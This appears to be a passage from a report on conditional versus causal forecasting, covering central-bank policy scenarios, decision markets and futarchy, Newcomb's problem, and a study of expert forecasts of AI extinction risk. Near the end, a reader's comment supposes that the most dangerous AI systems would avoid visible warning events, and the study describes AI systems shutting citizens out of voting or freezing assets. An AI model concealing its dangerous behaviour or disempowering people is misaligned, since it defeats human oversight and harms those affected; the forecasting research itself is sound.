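| Zero for two years | Inflation about half a point below the baseline | Output and inflation slightly above the baseline |
| Cut to 1% and held there for two years | Output and inflation below the baseline | A moderate boom, with inflation slightly above the baseline |

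In each row, both columns have the same interest-rate path, but their forecasts fall on opposite sides of the baseline for the same reason as in the invented example. Beyond a one-year horizon, demand shocks accounted for most of the unexpected movement in the funds rate, so a steep rise suggests strong demand. Producing the same rise through policy alone takes a series of larger policy shocks, which hold back output and inflation.

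The right-hand column needs causal assumptions, some of them strong. One is that a policy shock that raises the rate also lowers output and inflation at first, so the data mainly help to determine how large the effect is and how long it lasts. Antolín-Díaz and colleagues found that such assumptions often left in models with implausibly large effects. They therefore also required a policy shock to be the main cause of the unexpected change in the funds rate in late 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker tightened policy sharply. Even then, the range of likely outcomes was considerably wider than for the conditional forecast, because the size of a policy shock's effects remained uncertain.

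### Announcements that reveal and announcements that commit

The public faces the same ambiguity when a central bank announces future rates. In September 2012, the Federal Reserve said it expected to keep rates very low until mid-2015. People could have taken this as a sign that officials expected the economy to stay weak for years, or as a promise to support the recovery even after it strengthened. In the minutes, which Antolín-Díaz and colleagues quote, the Fed tried to rule out the first reading by explaining that the low rate "did not reflect an expectation that the economy would remain weak".

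Economists call the first type of announcement Delphic, after the oracle, and the second Odyssean, after Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast. A conditional forecast mixes the two, since a low rate might reflect weak demand, easy policy or both. When Antolín-Díaz and colleagues ruled out policy shocks in the scenario of a cut to 1%, their forecasts for output and inflation were even lower than the conditional ones.

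Naming the shocks also matters for events that nobody chooses. Regulators run stress tests to find out whether banks could survive a recession, and usually specify the recession by its path for GDP and unemployment. Antolín-Díaz and colleagues took one such path from the Federal Reserve's 2019 tests, in which output falls for five quarters and unemployment reaches 7%. They found that share prices and bank profits fell much further when a financial shock caused the recession than when other shocks did, and that oil prices moved in opposite directions in the two cases. A bank that prepared for an average of past recessions could therefore be badly unprepared for one caused by a financial shock.

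### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that even a correct estimate of the effect of a policy surprise may fail if the central bank adopts a new policy rule, because people base their decisions partly on what they expect policy to be. A new rule changes their expectations, and therefore their behaviour.

A small addition to the invented example shows the problem. Suppose firms borrow for two years, so output depends on this year's rate and on the rate that firms expect next year:

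y = d − 0.3 × (rate this year) − 0.4 × (expected rate next year)

Under the existing rule, firms have learned to expect half of any rise to last into the second year. A one-point surprise therefore lowers output by 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, as before. If the bank announces that it will keep every rise in place for two years, and firms believe it, a one-point rise lowers output by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. If the bank instead promises to reverse every rise within a year, the effect is 0.3. The estimate of 0.5 is correct for surprises under the old rule but wrong under either new rule.

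Balke and Pearl stress that Lucas's problem is separate from the confusion of conditioning with intervening. Lucas's problem arises because people notice the intervention, whereas the confusion would arise even in a physical system with no people. Cutting the arrows into the policy variable of a Bayesian network fixes only the confusion, because the probability tables for other variables may still change.

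### Small departures from the usual policy

In *Modest policy interventions* (2003), Leeper and Zha argue that many decisions are too ordinary to trigger this problem. In their theoretical model, a central bank occasionally switches between regimes of low and high money growth. People can't see which regime is in force, so they infer it from past money growth using Bayes' rule. A policy action has a direct effect, calculated by holding beliefs about the regime fixed, and a further effect if it leads people to suspect that the regime has changed.

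An analyst with a linear model can estimate only the direct effect of an intervention. To test whether that is enough, Leeper and Zha divide the size of the direct effect by the standard deviation of such effects under the current regime. They call the intervention "modest" if the result is well below 2. People who see an effect of ordinary size have no reason to revise their beliefs, so the linear forecast should be reliable.

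In the first version of the invented example, a policy surprise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so raising the rate by one point through policy alone takes a surprise of two standard deviations, which fails the test. A half-point rise would pass. A run of small surprises can also fail. Suppose the effects of policy accumulate over four quarters. Four surprises of one standard deviation each add up to four standard deviations. The sum of four independent surprises has a standard deviation twice that of a single surprise, so the score is 4/2, or 2. A single surprise of two standard deviations followed by three quarters with no surprise scores only 1. Leeper and Zha likewise found that a small but persistent intervention is more likely to undermine a linear model than a large but brief one.

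"Modest Policy Interventions" concludes that many of the options the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, meaning they are unlikely to make people think the policy regime has changed, yet large enough in their effects to matter. This is reassuring for a committee choosing between a quarter-point rise and no change, but it depends on restrictive conditions: policy must have followed one regime during the period that supplied the data, people must firmly believe that it still does, and the analyst must have identified the policy shocks correctly. A high score, which marks an intervention as unusually large, is only a warning, because even a large intervention may change behaviour very little if the alternative regime is very similar to the current one.

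Antolín-Díaz and colleagues extend the test to scenarios with several types of shock. Their score runs from 0.5, for a scenario that needs only ordinary shocks, to 1, for an extreme one. The two-year cut to 1% scored 0.83 when they allowed for uncertainty about the path. They describe this scenario as unlikely but not completely implausible. The recession caused by a financial shock scored 0.86, higher than the other recession's 0.68, partly because financial recessions are rare in the data.

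### Using several shocks to imitate a new rule

The modesty test helps little if the central bank wants to change its rule. One older method imposes the new rule by adding a policy surprise in each period. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, explain why this generally gives the wrong answer. Under this method, people keep expecting the old rule and are surprised every period, whereas if the bank announced the new rule, they would expect the new path from the start.

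Their alternative combines several types of policy shock, all of which people learn about on the first day. One shock might change today's rate, and another might be news that the rate will be higher next year. The analyst chooses the combination that makes people expect the same path of rates as they would under the new rule.

In the two-year example, an ordinary one-point surprise raises this year's rate by 1 and next year's expected rate by 0.5, and it lowers output by 0.5. Suppose the records also contain announcements that changed only next year's expected rate, and that each point of increase lowered output by 0.4. Adding half a point of this second shock brings next year's expected rise to 1, the same as this year's. Output then falls by 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, the correct answer for the rule that keeps every rise in place. The analyst didn't need to know how firms form expectations or why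 they care about next year's rate.

McKay and Wolf prove that this method works under two main conditions. The economy must be approximately linear, so that doubling a policy change roughly doubles its effect. Policy must also affect private decisions only through the current and expected path of the interest rate. Many standard models meet the second condition, but it fails if people think the central bank knows more than they do and treat its decisions as news about the economy. The method is least reliable in this Delphic case, where the public itself is conditioning on the rate. The linearity condition makes the method poorly suited to lasting changes such as a new inflation target.

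Evidence is also scarce. Matching every possible path over 20 quarters would take 20 distinct policy shocks, and McKay and Wolf used two: one that moved rates briefly and one that moved them more gradually. For each new rule, they looked for the combination of shocks that came closest to it and used that combination to study how a fall in investment would affect the economy. The two shocks could imitate several rules quite accurately, including one that targets total spending in the economy, but not a rule that holds the interest rate fixed.

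Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, call the theory elegant but doubt that economists can apply it. Once news about future policy counts as a separate shock, there are more shocks than observed variables, so economists can't estimate the effect of each from the data. This seems a serious objection to extracting all the shocks from a single vector autoregression. It is a weaker objection when researchers measure the shocks from outside evidence, but such evidence is scarce.

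*Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals* (Caravello, McKay and Wolf, 2024) combines ordinary forecasts, based on a large set of information, with estimates of the effects of policy shocks. In a wide class of linear models, an analyst can use these two to work out how the economy would have behaved under another policy rule, without identifying the demand, supply and other shocks that hit it. Conditional forecasting therefore still has a role in policy analysis, as long as the estimates of causal effects come from another source.

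### What a scenario has to specify

A conditional forecast can be made from the condition "the funds rate falls to 1% and stays there for two years" alone. To estimate a decision's effect, the forecaster must also state what causes the fall and what happens to everything else. Federal Reserve staff did this in May 2006, when they compared raising the rate to 5% with leaving it unchanged. Antolín-Díaz and colleagues report that the staff assumed financial markets fully anticipated the path and there were no significant supply shocks.

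The assumption about markets specifies who knows about the policy and when. Antolín-Díaz and colleagues asked what would have happened if the Federal Reserve had delayed its 2004 rate rises by a year, and found that announcing the delay in advance made relatively little difference. In standard theoretical models, announcements can have much larger effects, particularly when they concern the distant future. An author who doesn't say what markets know may therefore get very different answers from different modellers. The author should also state whether people see the policy as a single exception or a new rule, since this alone made the effect in the invented example range from 0.3 to 0.7.

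Leaving other shocks at their usual distribution is different from assuming they will be zero. When Antolín-Díaz and colleagues modelled a cut to 1% with the rate path fixed exactly and all other shocks set to zero, the probability that the economy would shrink in the third year was 0.4%. When they restored the usual uncertainty about both the rate path and the other shocks, it was 26%, the same as in the unconditional forecast. The first method would have made the cut appear to remove almost all risk of a recession.

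A scenario about a pause on AI training needs the same details. Its author should say whether the pause follows an accident or was chosen for other reasons, whether the usual chance of an accident remains, and how uncertain the length of the pause is. Expectations matter as much as they do for interest rates. A company that expects training to resume in six months might keep its researchers and buy more chips, while one that expects a permanent system of permits might move abroad or change its business.

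Central banks have made hundreds of interest-rate decisions, so economists can estimate what a typical policy surprise does and check whether a proposed change is unusual. There is no such record for pauses on AI training, and a national pause would be a large change. Its effects would depend heavily on how companies, investors and other governments responded, so forecasters would have to state their assumptions about those responses and test how much the forecast changes under different ones.

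## Markets that price the results of a decision

Central banks mostly get conditional forecasts from their own economists, but the economist Robin Hanson proposed getting them from people who bet. His 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, list examples such as unemployment if the Federal Reserve raises rates and a company's share price if it fires its chief executive. A decision market has a separate market for each option, and the decision maker compares the prices. Hanson called the application of this idea to government "futarchy". Voters would choose a measure of national welfare, and a policy would pass if traders expected welfare to be higher with it than without it.

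The bets come with a refund. Suppose a trader pays 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if unemployment falls after a rate rise. If the Federal Reserve leaves rates alone, the exchange cancels the bet and returns the 30 cents, so the trader gains or loses only in futures with a rate rise:

Expected profit = P(rate rise) × [P(unemployment falls | rate rise) − price]

Traders can expect to profit by buying below the conditional probability P(Y | X) and selling above it, so trading pushes the price towards that probability. The chance of a rate rise affects the size of the expected profit, but not the price at which it disappears. Even a perfectly accurate market of this kind therefore gives P(Y | X), which may differ from P(Y | do(X)).

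### An election that changes nothing

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, which a writer called Anders_H posted in 2015, invents a case in which the two differ. American voters are about to choose between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, hates Clinton and talks of a nuclear attack on a US city, so the voters set up a market to find out whether electing Clinton would raise the risk. By assumption, it would not. An attack can happen only if Kim survives a rebellion at home, and there are seven equally likely cases:

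| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim survives | 2 cases, 1 attack | 2 cases, 1 attack |
| Rebels overthrow Kim | 1 case, no attack | 2 cases, no attack |
| **Total** | 3 cases, 1 attack (33%) | 4 cases, 1 attack (25%) |

If somebody put either candidate in office, an attack would follow in two of the seven cases, or 29%. But the contracts would trade at 33 cents for Clinton and 25 cents for Bush, because Clinton is more likely to win if Kim survives. Voters who followed the prices would elect Bush to avoid a danger that does not depend on the election. The prices differ even though every trader knows the whole table, including that the election has no effect on whether an attack happens.

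A reader points out in a comment under the post that the timing of the news matters a lot. If news of Kim's fate arrives before trading ends, both contracts are worth 50 cents or both are worth nothing. The prices mislead only when they form before the news arrives and the election result depends on that news.

Anders_H also considers running separate markets for the case where Kim survives and the case where he falls, then weighting the prices by the probability of each case. This is the back-door adjustment, and it gives the correct 29% for both candidates. But the number of markets doubles with each yes-or-no confounder, so ten confounders would require 1,024 markets per candidate, nearly all of which would end in refunds. Traders would also have to agree on the list of confounders.

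### A real market in trick coins

The blogger Dynomight later restated the objection using coins, and Bolton Bailey turned one of the examples into a real market. Hanson quotes the rules in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). The organiser reveals which kind coin B is 24 hours before trading closes, then flips whichever coin has the higher price. Contracts on that coin pay $1 for heads, and buyers of contracts on the other coin get a refund.

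Before the reveal, traders bid coin B far above coin A, although they all knew that A was more likely to land heads. This was sensible because buyers were protected if B was the tails coin. If B turns out to be the heads coin, its price rises, the organiser flips it and the contract pays $1. If it turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses and the buyer gets a refund.

Hanson's analysis also allows for some chance, α, that the wrong coin has the higher price at the close. The early price of B should then be

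P(heads | B flipped) = 0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

With α at 5%, this is 96 cents. It drops below the 60 cents for coin A only if α exceeds 49%, when the final choice is almost random.

This market shows that real traders respond to the refund rule as the theory predicts, at least in a market designed to bring out the effect. The effect didn't harm the decision, because coin B's nature was public by the close and the final prices were right, but someone who acted on the early prices would have made a mistake.

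Dynomight's next version removes that safeguard. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes immediately. If it is 2, the organiser reveals coin B. Any other number changes nothing. The market is therefore equally likely to close before or after the reveal. In 200 repetitions, it would close before the reveal in about 100, and coin B would land heads in 59 of those. In the other 100, the reveal would lead to 59 wins and 41 refunds. That makes 118 wins from 159 flips, so the contract is worth 74 cents until the decision. The organiser will then flip the worse coin whenever the market closes before the reveal.

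The loss here is only one percentage point, but it can be much larger. Under the same rules, a trick coin with a 45% chance of being the heads coin would sell for 62 cents and still beat coin A.

### Information that arrives after the price

Hanson accepts that prices in both coin markets are badly biased and says decisions should not be based on a naive reading of them. He calls the problem "decision selection bias" and says it arises when someone makes a decision using information that arrived after the price formed. He says that he has discussed it since 1999 and that practical markets can avoid it. For the coin market with an uncertain closing date, he would open a new market before each time the organiser might have to choose, and let traders also bet on delaying the choice.

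*Decision Selection Bias*, another of Hanson's posts, describes a company board that knows more than the traders. An invented example with two equally likely cases shows how this can reverse the order of the prices:

| | Share price if the board dismisses the chief executive | Share price if the board keeps them | What an informed board does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chief executive's plan is sound | $100 | $120 | Keeps them |
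| The plan is failing | $110 | $80 | Dismisses them |
| **Average** | $105 | $100 | |

Traders who don't know which case they are in will price the shares at $110 given a dismissal and $120 given no dismissal, because they expect the board to choose well. On the traders' own information, dismissal is better by $5, even though the prices seem to favour keeping the chief executive. An informed board can safely ignore these prices, but an uninformed investor who used them to campaign for the chief executive would be making a mistake.

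Hanson recommends letting people with inside information trade, or publishing what they know, so that prices reflect the information that will influence the decision. He also recommends announcing the decision time clearly, so that traders needn't worry that the board will decide later with better information. The first remedy requires that insiders are allowed to trade, want to, and have enough money to move the price. The second requires that no important news arrives after the price is measured and before the decision is made. A company could meet both conditions for a board vote scheduled a few days ahead, but Congress could hardly meet them for a pause on AI training.

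He also argues that serious reversals are rare. He drew the example for a range of correlations between the two share prices and found few cases where the bias changed the advice. But he admits that theory has limits here because human behaviour is so complex, and says he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

### Letting the prices decide

A stronger version of Hanson's remedy takes the decision away from the insiders. *Decision Selection Bias* says that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision-maker uses information that the prices lack. That can't happen if the closing prices alone determine the decision. Anders_H similarly concluded in 2015 that the system would work in theory if the government committed absolutely to electing whichever candidate the closing prices favoured. On this argument, the problem affects advisory markets but not futarchy proper.

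The argument holds only if closing prices reflect everything the traders know and there is a last moment at which people can trade knowing which option will win. The coin market that might close on any day has no such moment. Earlier trades can also go wrong. Dynomight shows this with a proposal by the blogger Scott Alexander to let people bet on whether he would reinstate a banned commenter after reading their appeal. If he reads only appeals priced above 25%, a trader might see one at 30% and think its true chance is 20%. If the trader bets against reinstatement and is right, other people will probably come to agree, the price will fall below 25%, and everyone will get a refund. If the trader is wrong, the price will stay up and the bet will lose money. Sceptics therefore don't bet, and the price stays too high.

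*futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a post from January 2026, argues that traders can create the bias themselves, with no outside confounder. It imagines a proposal for a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square that would slightly reduce national welfare. Traders may believe that a market would approve such a luxury only when the economy is strong. Suppose, using numbers invented for this report, that welfare is equally likely to be 110 in a strong economy or 90 in a weak one, and that the statue lowers it by 1 in either case. If 80% of approvals come in strong economies and 80% of rejections in weak ones, the approval contract is worth 105 and the rejection contract 94. Yet average welfare would be 99 if the statue were built regardless of the economy and 100 if it were never built.

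The same reasoning makes useful policies look worse when adopting them suggests trouble. The post's example is a bailout, which traders might take as confirmation that a crisis is near. A pause on AI training could look worse for the same reason.

This outcome seems possible but not inevitable. If approval becomes certain before the close, it stops being a sign of a strong economy. A trader with enough money could then buy rejection contracts at 94, push their price above the approval price of 99, and own contracts worth 100 once the market rejects the statue. The bias therefore lasts only if traders remain unsure about the economy and each other's information until the market closes. According to the post, prices do improve when everyone is well informed, but that is also when a market is least useful.

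The post's evidence from real markets is thin. Ford once let employees bet on whether possible car features would interest customers, with payment depending on Ford testing the feature. Low-priced contracts turned out to be overpriced, and the post suggests that traders took a decision to test a feature as a sign of hidden merit. But Ford later said that some of the features never went to customers and that it may have cancelled those bets. Counting cancelled bets as failures would make the low-priced contracts look overpriced even if traders had priced them correctly.

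A weaker defence is that the prices need only rank the options correctly. Someone who overpays for an option that is about to win can't count on a refund, so competition should keep the leading price accurate, while errors in the price of an option with no chance do little harm. This requires the bias to shrink as an option gets closer to winning. It doesn't shrink in the coin market with a random closing date, where coin B wrongly leads at 74 cents, the price is fair to buyers and sellers, and no trader can profit by correcting the order. The defence also depends on traders with enough money to raise an undervalued option's price until it leads, because anyone who raises it only part of the way gets a refund.

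### Gaining from a worse decision

Besides responding to the refund rule, traders may try to influence the decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse option to win.

Suppose a market maker pays a trader $1,000 times the amount by which the trader's revision reduces the Brier score (the squared forecast error), but only for the option the decision maker chooses. The market gives option A an 80% chance of success, which a trader knows is correct. It gives option B 30%, but the trader knows the true figure is 75%. If the decision maker chooses B, the trader can expect to earn 1,000 × (0.75 − 0.30)² = $202.50 for correcting its forecast. Otherwise the correction earns nothing.

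If an honest trader raises B to 75%, option A still leads and the trader earns nothing. A dishonest trader also lowers A to 74%, so the decision maker chooses B. The trader then collects the $202.50 on average and loses nothing on the false price for A, because the market maker cancels that part of the bet. The decision maker gets an option that is five percentage points less likely to succeed than A.

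Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. As Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, explain, rules that always pick the option with the best forecast can fail to reward honesty whatever scoring rule the market uses. Chen and colleagues found the solution, which is to give every option some chance of selection and divide each payment by that chance. Let φⱼ be the chance of selecting option j, pᵢⱼ the trader's probability of outcome i under that option, and Δsᵢⱼ the improvement in the score if that outcome occurs. The expected payment is then

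Σⱼ φⱼ × Σᵢ pᵢⱼ × (Δsᵢⱼ / φⱼ) = Σⱼ Σᵢ pᵢⱼ × Δsᵢⱼ

The selection probabilities cancel, so the trader expects to earn the same as in a set of ordinary prediction markets, one for each option, that are all certain to settle. Changing which option leads no longer changes the expected payment, so the trader does best by reporting honestly.

In the example, suppose the decision maker picks the leading option 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time:

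| Report | Expected payment if the leader always wins | Expected payment if the leader wins 95% of the time and payments are divided by the chance of selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 80%, B 75% (honest) | $0 | $202.50 |
| A 74%, B 75% (dishonest) | $202.50 | $198.90 |

The honest trader now has a 5% chance of being paid for correcting B, and that payment would average $4,050. Lying about A costs $3.60 on average, because A may still be chosen and its result would then reveal the error.

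Hernán's team used the same kind of weighting for the nurses who stayed on hormones. In a decision market, each option's chance of being selected can depend on the prices, as long as a random draw makes the final choice and no option's chance is zero.

Wang and Pfeiffer adapt the idea to ordinary trading. A contract pays $1/φ if its option is chosen and its outcome occurs, where φ is the option's chance of being chosen. Otherwise the buyer gets nothing back. If the outcome has probability p once the option is chosen, the contract's expected value is φ × p × (1/φ) = p dollars. Option B has a 5% chance of being chosen and a 75% chance of success if it is, so its contract pays $20 but has a fair price of 75 cents. Buyers of B will usually lose their stake, so traders must accept large swings for the same average return.

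### The price of choosing at random

To get these honest forecasts, the decision maker must sometimes take an option that looks worse. In the example, this worsens the result by only a quarter of a percentage point on average, since B is chosen 5% of the time and is five points worse. The harm would be far greater if the inferior option were a disastrous war or a bad national law. Making the random choice rarer reduces this harm but increases the payments. At a 5% chance, the market maker could owe a single trader up to $20,000 for a perfect correction, and at 0.1% up to $1 million. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the same trade-off, in which taking inferior actions less often means larger worst-case losses.

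Dividing payments by the chance of selection matters as much as the randomness. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* calculates what happens if a government decides 5% of proposals by coin flip and leaves the contracts unchanged. In the bronze bull example, the gap between the two contracts shrinks only from 11 points to 10.4, and the government would have to flip a coin for about 92% of proposals to put the contracts in the right order. The post concludes that no payment scheme can both reward causal knowledge and let anyone act on it. Its calculation is right for unweighted contracts, but its conclusion conflicts with the result Wang and Pfeiffer describe. With weighted payments, the contracts would be worth 99 and 100, and the government could still follow the prices most of the time.

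Hanson proposes a less harmful alternative, rejecting at random 5% of the changes that would otherwise have passed, because failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. But a reader of *Decision Selection Bias* asks whether the contracts would also have to depend on the rejection being random. They probably would, unless the result is nearly certain before the draw. If a proposal has a 60% chance of winning on price, only 3 of every 43 rejections are random, so the price given rejection mostly reflects ordinary rejections. If the chance is 99%, 83% of rejections are random.

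Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and the decision maker acts freely, with the prices as a guide. On 20, a coin flip makes the decision and the bets count. The prices then reflect the decision's causal effects, even though the decision is usually not made at random, but traders have little reason to do research for bets that will probably be refunded. The scheme is also vulnerable to people with a stake in the outcome. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a contractor bidding for government work when bets count 1% of the time and officials otherwise follow the leading price in 80% of cases. The contractor could afford to risk about 160 times the value of the work to keep its own price high. Multiplying the stakes by 100 whenever bets count would cut that to about 1.6 times, which might still be enough to outspend honest traders.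 The proof that traders do best by betting honestly doesn't cover this contractor, because it assumes that traders care only about their expected winnings from the market.

Some decisions are fairly easy to randomise. Dynomight proposes collecting 100 ideas for expensive randomised trials, opening a market on the result of each, and funding 5 of them at random. The forecasts for the other 95 could then help funders choose 10 more. A foundation with many AI safety proposals could use a similar lottery for part of its budget.

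Elections sometimes provide the randomness naturally. Hanson has suggested bets that count only if the vote is almost tied, because small accidents then largely determine the winner. Dynomight cautions that a close result can have effects of its own. If one candidate would respond to a narrow defeat by stirring up riots, the market may make the other candidate look dangerous.

A decision maker who needs only a recommendation can avoid randomising by paying one adviser according to how good the outcome is, which gives the adviser a reason to recommend the best option. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites a proof by Oesterheld and Conitzer that, when reports drive the decision, one can truthfully elicit only the expected utility of the recommended action. The decision maker wouldn't learn how close the second-best option was, or why it was worse.

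### Newcomb's problem

The objections so far assume that a decision maker needs the interventional probability, which some philosophers dispute. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected result conditional on taking it. Causal decision theory counts only what the action would cause. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* credits Caspar Oesterheld with noticing in 2017 that futarchy implements the evidential theory.

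The usual test case is Newcomb's problem. In the version in Stern's *The Chances of Choices*, a player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the player would take it alone, and has otherwise left it empty.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whatever the player does. Conditioning on the choice gives an expected $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the evidential theory favors taking one. The causal theory favors taking both, because the choice can't change whether the money is there. *Can you control the past?* works through the case in which the player thinks there is a 1% chance that the box is full. Taking one box is then worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, and the $1,000 difference is the same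 at any other probability. In a decision market with refunds, a contract paying $1 if the box is full would trade at 99 cents conditional on the player taking one box and 1 cent conditional on taking both, so a player who followed the market would take one box.

Some evidential theorists have argued that the two theories agree once the chooser's own reasons are known. Stern names Ellery Eells and Huw Price as prominent defenders of this view. The predictor presumably relies on something that also inclines the player towards one choice, and the player can notice that inclination before acting. If the box is full for 90% of people who feel drawn to taking only one box, it is full for 90% of those who do so and 90% of those who change their minds and take both. The action adds no evidence about the box, so the evidential theory also recommends taking both.

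The defence fails if the predictor can also foresee whether the player will act on the inclination. Stern says philosophers now widely accept such exceptions. The defence also applies more naturally to one person than to a market, since traders can't feel the inclinations of a board or a legislature. Hanson's advice to let insiders trade is an attempt to supply that missing knowledge, as is including questions about the decision-maker in a decision forecast.

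Even a committed evidential decision theorist should hesitate to act on the prices in the earlier examples, because evidential choosers condition on their own evidence, not the traders'. A board that knows its chief executive's plan is failing should dismiss the executive under either evidential or causal decision theory. A voter who has heard that Kim survived should expect the same 50% risk under either candidate. Most of the practical case against naive decision markets therefore doesn't depend on the answer to Newcomb's problem.

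### Whether a choice is an intervention

Glymour and Meek argued in 1994 that evidential and causal decision theorists could use the same formula for expected value but condition on different events. In Newcomb's problem, evidential theorists condition on taking one box, while causal theorists condition on an intervention to take one box, which shares no causes with the prediction and so gives no evidence about it. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* quotes them as saying that the difference "does not turn on any difference in normative principles". On this view, the two sides disagree about whether an intervention occurs when somebody decides.

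Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2015) revisits the proposal and extends it to "exotic" problems involving crystal balls and time travellers, in which a chooser may already have news from the future. Stern's *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* gives a less fantastic example of why these cases are difficult. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight, which can be caused by smoking or by a much more dangerous genetic condition. Suppose 10% of babies have the condition and all of them are underweight, while the other babies are underweight 50% of the time if the mother smokes and 5% of the time if she doesn't. Given the oracle's news, the probability of the condition is 18% if she smokes and 69% if she doesn't. Smoking doesn't change the baby's genes, and the gap would remain even if a coin flip decided whether she smoked. It arises because the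 probabilities are conditioned on low weight, a common effect of smoking and the condition, as in Berkson's paradox.

Stern's other objection is that a choice can be misleading evidence when the odds themselves are uncertain. Suppose two meteorologists forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai, which have no causal connection. One gives each an 80% chance, the other gives each 40%, and one of them has the right odds for both. Someone who trusts them equally should start with a 60% probability of bad air. Seeing rain in New Orleans makes the first meteorologist more credible and raises that probability to 67%. Similarly, if choosers are unsure how likely they were to choose as they did, their choice may be evidence about which theory of the world is right, and so change their forecast of an outcome to which the choice has no causal link.

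Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, raises the more basic difficulty that if earlier causes fully determine a choice, there is no outside intervention to condition on, yet people and robots in that position still have decisions to make. He prefers to calculate each action's expected value under each causal hypothesis, then average the results, weighted by the probabilities the chooser gave the hypotheses before acting. This is enough to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the contents are fixed in each hypothesis. The hard part, as elsewhere, is specifying the causal hypotheses.

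Stern instead defends the shared formula by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. Requiring choosers to know exactly how likely they are to pick each option solves the meteorologist problem but not the oracle problem. A stricter requirement, that every option be equally likely, solves both when combined with a different way of using the oracle's news. Stern admits that this stricter requirement may be too demanding, since people usually already lean one way when they come to a decision. A decision market meets the first requirement if it publishes the odds before a random draw, and the second if a fair coin settles the decision.

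## Expert forecasts of AI extinction risk given a warning event

Researchers usually estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction by surveying people rather than running a prediction market, because nobody could collect on a winning bet. They can also use surveys to learn which earlier events would change people's estimates. In *Conditional Trees*, written for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the events that would be most informative to forecasters about the risk.

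The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and began with interviews of about an hour with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The study defines extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Interviewees then named events that would make them revise their estimates, usually a series of increasingly worrying signs at three dates before 2100. Question writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

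In a screening round, eight superforecasters spent about a minute answering each question. The team then put a short list of questions to the same eight people and to 11 experts, who had more time to answer. On average, the superforecasters put the extinction risk at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. Each expert saw only some of the questions, so four to six experts answered each one.

McCaslin and colleagues arranged the most informative questions in conditional trees, which they describe as simplified Bayesian networks. In these diagrams, each event branches into yes and no, and every path ends in a probability of extinction. They explain in a footnote that they did not require the links to be causal, "nor did we probe expert models for causality in the interviews". Cutting an arrow in one of these trees would therefore not give the effect of causing an event.

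### How the study measures information

To compare questions, the team calculated each one's "value of information", or how much a forecaster should expect the answer to change their estimate of the extinction risk. Let p be the forecaster's current estimate, p₁ the estimate if the event happens and p₀ the estimate if it doesn't. The study measures the size of a change from p to p₁ by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

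D(p₁, p) = p₁ ln(p₁/p) + (1 − p₁) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p)]

Value of information = P(event) × D(p₁, p) + P(no event) × D(p₀, p)

Dividing this by its largest possible value, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that learning the answer would remove on average. For example, a superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of one warning event at 0.5%, but would have raised the extinction risk to 10% if the event happened. This gives a score of 25%, the highest anyone's answers produced for that event.

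Most scores were far lower. But among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

The score depends only on the joint probabilities of the event and the outcome, so it contains no causal information. In the invented example of AI labs and safety audits, learning whether a lab has had an audit would score 2.1% for predicting incidents, which would rank third on the superforecasters' list. The score would be the same under all three explanations of the example's figures.

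### What a warning event reveals and what it provokes

Both groups gave their highest average score for 2030 to an event the study calls an "administrative disempowerment warning shot". It would occur if AI systems shut many people in a country out of some important part of life, for instance by keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. Freezing the assets of 1% of the population for a year would also count, as would restricting the movement of more than 3% for three months.

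The five experts who answered this question rated extinction 1.9 times as likely given the event as they did overall. The superforecasters averaged 13.4 times, but nearly all of that came from one person who rated it 100 times as likely. The other seven averaged no change.

A reader, Will Aldred, was surprised that the experts' estimates of extinction risk rose so much given a warning event. Such an event would suggest that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, but it could also frighten governments and companies into taking the danger seriously, and Aldred wasn't sure which effect would be larger. He added that the most dangerous AI systems would probably be good at avoiding such events. If so, a visible incident might even be mildly reassuring about the system that caused it.

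The study's team replied that very few experts had answered, and that this particular event might not provoke a useful reaction or might be especially hard to recover from. They also reported an opposite result from another of their projects, in which many of the same people considered warning events that cause mass deaths or a lot of damage. The worried group expected a lower extinction risk if those events happened, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

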